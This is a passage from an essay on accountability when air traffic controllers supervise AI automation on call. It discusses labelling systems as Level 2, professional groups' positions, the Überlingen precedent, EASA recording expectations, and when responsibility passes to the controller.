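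Until this question is answered, a provider has a reason to label an on-demand system as Level 2, because the system would then fall within existing guidance and the controller would remain accountable on paper. But she would be responsible for supervision she could not carry out. Authorities should therefore check how controllers are rostered as well as how the system is labelled. A controller who nominally oversees several sectors while doing other work does not have the full oversight that Level 2 accountability depends on.

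Professional groups have objected to giving automation this much authority. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It explicitly included air traffic control and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority. This position would rule out continuous monitoring as well as on-demand supervision, since the automation acts in both. IFATCA, the controllers' international federation, has long had a less absolute automation policy. It wants controllers to keep overall control, to be active rather than passive users, and to have clearly defined legal responsibilities. A design could define those responsibilities clearly and still leave the controller passive.

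Both groups represent people whose jobs automation may change, but their argument does not depend on that interest. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a danger she could have known about and had the time and means to prevent. A controller on call gets no warning of a silent failure, much like the second controller at Überlingen, who was resting out of earshot when the conflict developed. Blaming her for not noticing would mean expecting her to watch traffic that the provider had told her she could leave.

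A controller who is called late may know what is wrong but not have enough time to act. If only 5% of takeovers succeed with a two-minute warning, 19 out of 20 controllers would fail in her place, and the fault lies with whoever decided that two minutes were enough. If the system calls her in good time with accurate information and she ignores the call, or leaves her post without a replacement, she bears part of the responsibility. But if nine out of ten calls are false, the provider has made a slow response more likely and shares the blame for it.

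Most of the relevant decisions are made long before an accident. The provider sets the traffic cap, the threshold for calling the controller and the controller's other duties, the developer decides which failures the system can detect, and the regulator approves the result. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the Zurich control provider of negligent homicide in 2007 and acquitted four other employees. Responsibility can therefore extend to the people who organise the work as well as those on duty, although courts in other countries may decide differently.

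Good records make a fair judgement more likely. EASA wants recordings that start no later than the AI system does, let investigators reconstruct its inputs and outputs, and show when the system and its user stopped working together properly. They may include images of what the user did at her workstation. For an on-call controller, they should also show what she was doing before the call and what appeared on her screen when it came. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether the call came late or she responded slowly. Official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, but others might use the recordings to assign blame, so controllers would also want to know who else may use them.

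The provider also has to define when responsibility passes to the controller. If it passes when the system calls her, she becomes responsible for aircraft she has not yet seen. In a three-minute takeover, each aircraft flies another 24 nautical miles before she gives an effective instruction. If it passes only when she confirms she has a picture of the traffic, the provider remains responsible for those three minutes and has a strong reason to make sure the automation's last clearances are safe.
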